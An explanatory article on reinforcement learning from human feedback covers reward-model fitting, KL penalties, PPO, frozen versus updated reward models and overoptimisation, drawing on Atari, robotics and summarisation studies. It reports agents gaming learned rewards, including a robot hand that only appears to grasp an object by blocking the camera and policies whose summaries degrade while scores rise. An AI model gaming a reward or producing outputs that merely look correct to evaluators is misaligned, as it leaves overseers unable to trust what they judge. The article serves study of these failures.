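# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how preference scores are collected, fitted and frozen

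## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People see two or more outputs for the same request and say which is best. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives any output a single number predicting how much people would prefer it. They then train the system to produce outputs that get higher numbers.

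Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI researchers applied it to short texts in 2019, summaries in 2020 and general instructions in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text, produces a name, then fragments about state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

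Developers now use RLHF in this later stage alongside training that imitates example answers and training that rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert places RLHF between the two, as the tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The pipeline

The usual reference case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure as three steps. Separating the collection of judgements from the fitting of the reward model gives four:

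1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers (the people who produce the training judgements, here about 40 contractors) wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations, which made it more likely to produce text like them.
2. Collection of comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them from best to worst.
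3. Fitting the reward model. The team took a language model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word, and put in a layer that gives one number. They trained this model to predict the labellers' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model from the first step became the policy, the model in training. It answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. The reward model's own weights did not change.

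A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, each recording which of two outputs a labeller preferred. Four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. The team therefore kept all the comparisons for a prompt together as one training item.

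Labellers preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers can repeat steps two to four, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on outputs generated before reinforcement learning, then used to score outputs generated during it.

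### Why people compare instead of writing a formula

Reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and its classic successes came in domains such as games, where a program can compute the reward. Many tasks have no such reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A designer could write a rough approximation of that function, but training on it often produces behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designer intended.

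Text has the same difficulty. Researchers on summarisation had long relied on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested ROUGE against labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. When the summaries came from models trained only by imitation, ROUGE gave the labellers' preferred summary the higher score about 57% of the time. For a model trained with human feedback, whose summaries were better, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

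Demonstrations avoid the formula, and the InstructGPT pipeline starts with them, but they are limited as the only source of training. Imitation pushes a model towards the exact words of the example, so training may penalise an invented fact no more than a harmless synonym. Someone also has to produce the example, and a person can recognise a good backflip by an oddly shaped robot without being able to steer the robot through one. Similarly, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that tone, politeness or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer, and that people find it much easier to choose between two candidate responses than to write an ideal one.

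Labellers can compare outputs or rate each one on a scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained ratings, and that tests on artificial tasks suggested comparisons were almost as useful. A strict labeller and a lenient one may give the same summary a 4 and a 6 but still agree that it is better than another. However, a comparison does not record how much better the preferred output is.

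### Why a model stands in for the people

The policy needs a score for every output it generates during training. An episode consists of one prompt, one complete response and one score. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes for each policy and collected about 60,000 human labels for their summarisation models. Stiennon and colleagues ran 1 million episodes and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, or roughly fifteen episodes for every comparison. Their training set had already taken thousands of hours of labellers' time. Labelling every episode would have taken many times longer, and the team would have had to repeat the work for each new policy.

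The reward model removes this bottleneck because it generalises from the comparisons and can immediately score outputs that no labeller has seen. These scores can be wrong, and nobody checks them during training.

### From choices to scores

A comparison is a choice and reinforcement learning needs a number, so the fit requires an assumption about how the two relate. RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

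P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The function on the right is the logistic function. It turns a difference of zero into a 50% chance and approaches 0% or 100% as the difference grows in either direction. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate the chance that one player will beat the other.

The formula can also be used to turn choices into scores. Suppose labellers compare A and B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. The odds in favour of A are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 1, so A should score about one point more than B. Stiennon and colleagues used the same formula to interpret their own scores. They had filtered out some reference summaries for length, profanity or a few other reasons, and later found that their reward model rated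 the discarded ones more than half a point lower on average. They translated a half-point gap into odds of about 1.6 to 1.

Training finds such differences by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. For one comparison the loss is

−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser))) )

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the labeller's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 each time a labeller chooses A and 1.31 each time a labeller chooses B. Over the hundred comparisons, different gaps give these averages:

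| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss when 73 of 100 choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.583 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.667 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.859 |

The loss is lowest when the score gap is near 1. A smaller gap understates the labellers' preference, and with a larger one, the 27 choices that went the other way add heavily to the loss.

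The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the model learns only differences. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, adding 5 to both gives 6 and 5, but the predicted preference stays at 73% and the loss is unchanged, so a score of 6 has no meaning by itself. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because every comparison is between outputs for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to all the answers to one prompt and subtracting 3 from all the answers to another would not change the loss. A higher score for a poem than for a tax calculation is therefore no evidence that people would like the poem more. Teams fix the zero point by convention; Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

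The unit, by contrast, does carry meaning. Doubling every score would turn the prediction of 73% into 88%, which the data would contradict.

The Bradley–Terry model is convenient but doesn't describe people's choices exactly. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when one output is far better than the other, but people misread or press the wrong button at some steady rate however easy the choice is. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Bradley–Terry also gives each output a single score, as if everyone judged outputs by the same standard.

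### The training objective

With the reward model in place, the policy could simply train for the highest expected score. Developers usually add a second term. They keep a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's outputs over the training prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of ln(policy probability / reference probability). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. For an output that has become twice as probable, the logarithm is about 0.7 nats.

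The coefficient β (beta) sets the penalty for each nat of drift. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so one point of reward offsets 50 nats. In a response of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), 50 nats would let the probability of every token rise by about 10%. A gain of one point corresponds to a shift from an even split among labellers to a 73% preference.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style, such as whether a passage was positive in tone, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The objective has an exact mathematical solution, but for a large language model developers can only approximate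 it through training.

InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, which trained the model further on ordinary text from GPT-3's original data. The team added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

### Two ways of raising the score

All the OpenAI language projects described here used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the fourth step. In InstructGPT, one update works roughly as follows. The policy writes responses to a batch of 512 prompts. The reward model scores each complete response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. A separate network, the value function, predicts the reward. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make a response's tokens more probable if it did better than predicted and less probable if it did worse. InstructGPT's training repeated this round 500 times, with a new batch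 each time, for a total of 256,000 episodes.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each step. One batch is a small and noisy sample, and a large change based on it could ruin the policy. PPO divides each token's new probability by the one it had when the policy wrote the response. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a token being encouraged, or falls below 0.8 for one being discouraged. The limit is measured from a very recent version of the policy, so five hundred small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty increases with that total distance.

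Best-of-n sampling raises the score without training the policy. The model draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method is simple, but each answer takes n times as much computation to generate. The output distribution stays fairly close to the original model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact expression for the KL divergence between the two, log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

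### Freezing, and pushing too far

PPO and best-of-n sampling both use the reward model without changing it. A reward model is frozen when its weights stay fixed while another model trains to raise its score. Once the reward model has been fitted to the dataset of comparisons, no new human judgement enters the training signal until someone trains a new reward model. Labellers may still review the finished policy's outputs, and a company may decide on their advice not to release the policy, but their verdicts do not change how the reward model scores outputs.

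Freezing the reward model is optional, and the earliest of these projects did not do it. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model at the same time, so people kept judging the policy's latest behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues tried both arrangements. In the offline version, they collected every training comparison on outputs of the original language model and fitted the reward model once, which made the process much simpler. In the online version, they fitted it before the first episode and then 19 more times as new labels came in. The reward model still stayed fixed between fits, for an average of 100,000 episodes.

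How long a reward model can safely stay frozen depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against it. The reward model's score is a proxy reward. Developers want better outputs, and researchers use the term gold reward for whatever measure stands for that, such as fresh human judgements. Training for high proxy scores makes outputs that people would like more common, but also outputs that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising and begins to fall. Gao and colleagues, who measured how the gap between the two rewards grows, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation with human judges. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but a lot made them worse while the predicted preference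 kept rising.

### Where error can enter

A bad result at the end of this pipeline can start in any of four places, and the remedies differ.

A labeller's judgement may itself be mistaken. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on many pairs at least one labeller must have departed from any common standard. Labellers also had to guess what was wanted, since they had not written the prompts. Scattered errors like these average out over many comparisons, but even a perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce a mistake that most labellers share, such as trusting a confident answer they cannot check.

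Pooling comparisons across people can go wrong even if each person judges perfectly. The 73% preference for A in the worked example could come from labellers who all waver between A and B, or from 73 people who are sure of A and 27 who are sure of B. In both cases the loss is the same, the fitted gap is one point, and the policy learns to favour A for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns a model with a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

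Fitting the reward model can introduce errors because the model has limited capacity and is trained on a limited number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of outputs. It may learn to reward a feature that often accompanies good answers, such as length, wherever that feature appears. Collecting more comparisons, and more varied ones, reduces this problem but does not correct a bias that the labellers share.

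Finally, optimisation can magnify the reward model's errors. A reward model may predict labellers' choices well on ordinary outputs but still score a few kinds of output far too high. These errors hardly matter on a random sample, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. The same flaw can therefore do little harm after light optimisation and dominate the outputs after much more.

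## Atari games and simulated robots, with the reward model updated or frozen

To test whether comparisons could replace a written reward, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had one: seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents, which are the policies that played the games and controlled the robots, never received the game score or the simulator's reward. The team used the scores and rewards to measure progress and, in some runs, to generate artificial comparisons in place of human ones.

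The team also removed indirect hints. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch. They removed the signal that an episode had ended, because episodes often end when a robot falls over or a player dies, which would reveal that falling or dying is bad.

### Three processes at once

The agent's training, the collection of comparisons and the refitting of the reward model ran side by side, so the reward changed while the agent was training on it. For each comparison, people saw two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long.

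Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of each task and, for the Atari games, first played for five minutes. They chose from four answers: left, right, tie and "can't tell". The program recorded a tie as an even split, which pushes the reward model towards equal scores for the two clips, and discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

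The reward model scored each time step, and a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula was the sum over its steps. An Atari clip had 25 steps, and a comparison did not show which of them had determined the choice. The reward model had to learn this from many overlapping examples.

The 10% allowance for random answers keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. One wrong answer on an obvious pair therefore adds at most about 3 to the loss, however far apart the scores are.

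The team usually fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised scores. To choose the next queries, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. The benefit was uncertain, since choosing pairs at random worked better in some tasks. In a follow-up project, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found no gain from this selection method and went back to random choice (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018).

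### What it cost and how well it worked

Each robot task used 700 human comparisons, and each Atari game used 5,500. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In an Atari run, the 5,500 pairs of clips covered 275,000 of the agent's 50 million time steps, or about half a percent. The team estimated that such a run cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little.

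On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. People were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the similar bonus in the simulator's own reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, agents did slightly better on average than with the true reward, probably because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent got useful guidance sooner.

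Results on Atari were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 artificial comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. Agents learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched those trained on the true reward. Agents trained on human comparisons mostly did as well as those trained on artificial ones, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

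In Enduro, a driving game, however, the agent trained on human choices beat the one trained on the game's score with the same type of algorithm. The score rises when the player overtakes other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely does, so the agent can learn little from the score at first. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The results with human comparisons come from a single run per task, so small differences between tasks are weak evidence.

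The team also trained behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips and got a less elegant flip.

### Comparisons from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. In one variant, they collected all comparisons at the start of training, on the agent's early behaviour. This offline version did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots without end.

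The comparisons in this test were artificial and followed the true score exactly, so labelling mistakes cannot explain the failure. The early clips are a more likely cause. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so these clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that letting the ball past is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the distribution of situations changed as the agent learned and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

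Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) add in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the same project, that the errors can be overestimates of reward. When feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations for which the reward model has no labels. If the reward model scores one of them too high, training makes the agent seek it out.

### New agents on a finished reward model

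The Pong result leaves open whether the problem was freezing the reward model at all or freezing it too soon. Ibarz and colleagues distinguished these explanations by freezing reward models at the end of successful runs.

The experiments used nine Atari games. Six had appeared in the 2017 project. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, were added because an agent that explores at random makes almost no progress in them. To help with exploration, agents first imitated recordings of an expert player. They then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that received up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them artificial, spread over the whole run. The reward model was refitted after each round of 100,000 steps and stayed fixed in between. When people did the labelling, new labels arrived only about every twelve rounds, or 1.2 million steps.

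The team took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier than one that was still improving. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Plots of single runs in these three games show the predicted reward rising while the actual score collapses. The team reports no such collapse in the other six games.

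During joint training, the score also sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the score recovered. This failure lasted only when the reward model was frozen.

Ibarz and colleagues trace part of the problem to timing. Their reward models tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. If a reward model gives credit a moment early, when the player approaches a treasure, an agent might collect that credit repeatedly by stepping back and forth without ever picking the treasure up. The reward models also had trouble learning how large a reward was, which comparisons do not record. In two of the three games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contained none, and the comparison was a tie.

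### Why updating helps

A learned model generally makes reliable predictions only for inputs like those in its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, regards unfamiliar inputs as a greater danger for the reward model than for the agent, because further training can sometimes repair an agent whose inputs have changed, provided the reward model is still sound.

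When the reward model is updated during training, behaviour that it scores too highly soon makes up a noticeable share of the clips shown to people. They reject it, and the next refit lowers its score. If the reward model is frozen, the agent keeps getting rewarded for that behaviour.

Updating helps less when the reward model underrates good behaviour. The agent has no reason to try that behaviour, so people seldom see it in a clip and get the chance to prefer it. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, even when the reward model was updated throughout. They needed the expert's recordings to reach the parts of the game where they could score points.

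This also explains how a reward model can work well for one agent and fail for the next. Its labels cover the situations the first agent encountered, and a new agent encounters different ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They varied the first agent's total training from 1 to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons constant. Longer training improved the first agent, but new agents trained with the resulting reward model did worse. With the longest training, nearly all the labelled clips showed fast running. The team suspects that the reward model therefore had little relevant data for scoring a new agent's stumbling.

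In a small grid world with two rooms, the same team found false peaks in the reward model's scores in the room the first agent had seldom visited. Averaging five reward models flattened the peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. This may not carry over to harder tasks, because the environments were simple and the researchers doubt whether the failures in Atari have exactly the same cause.

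Some fixed reward functions still work when a new agent is trained on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. New agents trained on the corrected versions reached near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new agent for about as many steps as the repair took.

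Another approach is to label situations before any agent reaches them. DeepMind (2019) proposed generating hypothetical behaviour, including unsafe behaviour, and asking people to judge it. The agent would start work only once the reward model could predict their judgments. In 2025, researchers working on language models tested the more direct remedy of updating the reward model during training.

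### The hand in front of the camera

All these remedies depend on people recognising bad behaviour, which they failed to do in one of the 2017 experiments. People judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI reported the case as an anecdote, with a short animation and no figures.

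People had seen the behaviour and approved of it, so the reward model was accurately predicting their choices, not extrapolating. Fresh comparisons would have confirmed its score.

Such an error can persist however much data is collected. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and that a hand covering the object looks the same on video whether or not it has a grip. Evaluators who see this image think there is a 90% chance of a grip, so they value it at 0.9. An agent that tries to grasp the object succeeds half the time and visibly drops it otherwise. Its average true value is 0.5, but evaluators value its behaviour at 0.45 on average. An agent that only holds its hand in front of the object has a true value of 0, but evaluators value its behaviour at 0.9 every time. More comparisons would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise, but would not help evaluators tell apart two situations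 that look identical.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites the robot hand and proves a general version of the problem. It assumes that people choose according to what they believe happened, and that each situation always produces the same picture. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the evaluators. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, which the paper calls unrealistic. The same problem arises with language models when an answer convinces evaluators without being correct.

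The simulator's standard rewards for the robot tasks deduct points for large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed this deduction from the reward they used to evaluate the agents.

People's choices can also depart from the intended goal even when they see everything they need. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference and sometimes rewarded the agent for letting the ball drop and collecting an easy hit on the restart. The annotators kept providing labels throughout the run, but they applied the same standard. Clearer instructions might have helped. For the robot hand, OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth and see whether the hand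 had reached the object.

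## Summarising Reddit posts with a fixed reward model

When OpenAI researchers moved from games to text, they at first kept collecting comparisons during training. Ziegler and colleagues believed this would be crucial, because a reward model fitted to the original model's summaries would soon have to score quite different ones. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained against a fixed reward model instead, largely because online collection had made label quality hard to control.

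### Labels collected during training

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labellers working through Scale AI saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options. The predicted chance that a labeller picks an output is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

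Five thousand such choices were enough to train a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or a descriptive style, and the online and offline versions did equally well. For the harder task of summarising, the team used 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labellers preferred the online model's summary to the offline model's for roughly two-thirds of the texts. Part of this gap may be chance, because training runs varied a good deal and the team could not afford to repeat many of them with human labels.

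Labellers preferred the online models' summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The team found this worrying because the models had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the models' summaries.

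The copied summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained only by imitation, which paraphrased and often swapped names, the figures were 8 and 19. Labellers were told to mark down invented information but were told nothing about copying, so copying was a safe way to satisfy the instructions.

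This does not explain why labellers also rejected the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers wanted to work fast and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The reward model had learned the labellers' choices well enough, but those choices were not the ones the researchers wanted.

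Online collection made this hard to notice. Labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy produced the outputs, and by the time Scale identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Scale also tested labellers with questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. These test questions used outputs of the original model, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy changed.

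A bug showed how little control labellers had over training. In the cheerful-style task, they were told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A code change then reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the text stayed fluent. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as Toyota's workers can halt an assembly line.

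### The move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues ended by proposing a compromise in which researchers would collect a batch of comparisons on the original model's outputs, fit the reward model, freeze it and train the policy. They would then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs, refit the reward model on all the data so far, and repeat.

Stiennon and colleagues used this plan for Reddit posts. Many Reddit users end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a one- or two-sentence summary, and the team used these as the references. They started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts on certain sensitive topics and posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the results. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships.

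The team also changed how they worked with labellers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. New labellers received paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements.

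For each comparison, labellers wrote down how they understood the summaries before seeing the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. Labellers then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred, so confident and hesitant choices counted equally.

### How well people agreed

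On pairs of summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference that means little given margins of error of two and four points. In the 2019 project, two authors judging Reddit summaries picked the same one of four 61% of the time. For an author and a labeller, the paper gives 38% in one place and 46% in another. Agreement is easier with two options than with four, so the percentages from the two projects are not comparable. However, labellers clearly agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other in the 2019 project, but not in the later one.

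In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying scored poorly on Reddit posts. Copying the opening of a news article still beat the reference summary, so the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the copied opening at least three points higher than the reference on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been reasonable.

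Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. This limits how often any reward model can correctly predict a single label. If two labellers judge each pair independently, the range of this limit can be calculated from their agreement rate.

- If every pair were equally difficult, 72% agreement would mean that about 83% of labellers prefer one summary and 17% the other, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. A perfect model would always predict the majority's choice and would be right 83% of the time.
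- If 44% of pairs were obvious and the other 56% were coin tosses, labellers would again agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.28). A perfect model would then be right only 72% of the time.

Real pairs lie in between, so the ceiling is between 72% and 83%, however much data the team collects. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was already close to the lower end of that range. On pairs from a supervised model of the same size, it matched the labeller's choice 70% of the time, and a second labeller did so 71% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with feedback, the figures were 62% for the reward model and about 60% for a second labeller.

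Taking the majority judgement of three labellers per pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

### Training and results

The reward model began as the model fine-tuned on reference summaries, with a new final layer that outputs the score. The layer's random starting values and the order of the data affected the result, so the team trained three to ten versions and kept the one that best predicted held-out comparisons. They then shifted its scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

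The policy started from the same fine-tuned model and received one reward per complete summary. The KL coefficient was 0.05, so a one-point gain in reward could offset the penalty for 20 nats of divergence from the reference model. The final 1.3B policy was 18 nats from its reference model, for a penalty of 0.9 points, and the 6.7B policy was at 14 nats.

Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7B policy reached about 70%.

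Length accounts for some of this. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the policies settled at the longest length allowed. To separate length from other qualities, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the ratio to one, for equal lengths, the 6.7B policy's share fell from 70% to about 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

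The remaining lead seems to be real. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against judging a model with the same pool of labellers whose choices trained it, because a mistake the labellers shared would raise both the training reward and the final score. The 2020 evaluation also used the same pool, but its labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Labellers also rated summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the policies trained with feedback beat the supervised models on all three, most clearly on coverage.

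The comparison gives RLHF an advantage in one respect. The supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, because the team considered it too expensive to have labellers spend thousands of hours writing better examples. The results therefore do not show that labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

### Training too hard against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far policies could be optimised against a reward model before its scores became unreliable. They used PPO to train a series of policies against one fixed 1.3B reward model, an earlier version than the one used for the main results. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near the reference model and others moved far away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

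Light optimisation improved the summaries. The best ones had a predicted reward near the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' preference fell further and further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the two were negatively correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

The team published examples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the reference model. In a 48-token summary, that policy made each token about 180 times as probable as the reference model did, on a geometric average. By the same calculation, the final 1.3B policy made each token about 45% more probable.

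One post came from an athletic man of 28 who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then says the delay is harming his progress "academically", though the post does not mention studying, and ends with a plea for a change of "policy". All eight published examples follow the same template, with a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", an insult and a plea containing "pls". They still convey the rough gist of the posts.

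Separate tests of the final reward models found milder versions of two of these habits. The first was favouring requests for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model did so about a quarter of the time. Relationship posts dominated the data, and the question suits most of them, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward it everywhere. The second habit was favouring longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time.

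The comparisons used to train the reward model included nothing like the 250-nat policy's summaries. The team fitted four successive versions, each on all the comparisons collected so far:

| Version of the reward model | Comparisons (rounded) | Most strongly optimised summaries among them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11,000 | None (references and a supervised model only) |
| Second | 42,000 | Best of 8, 1.2 nats from the supervised model |
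| Third | 47,000 | Best of 63, 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | 65,000 | PPO, 19 nats |

The test used the third version of the reward model. About four-fifths of its comparisons involved only references and summaries from supervised models, and the rest went no further than 3.2 nats. At 250 nats, the reward model was therefore extrapolating far beyond its data.

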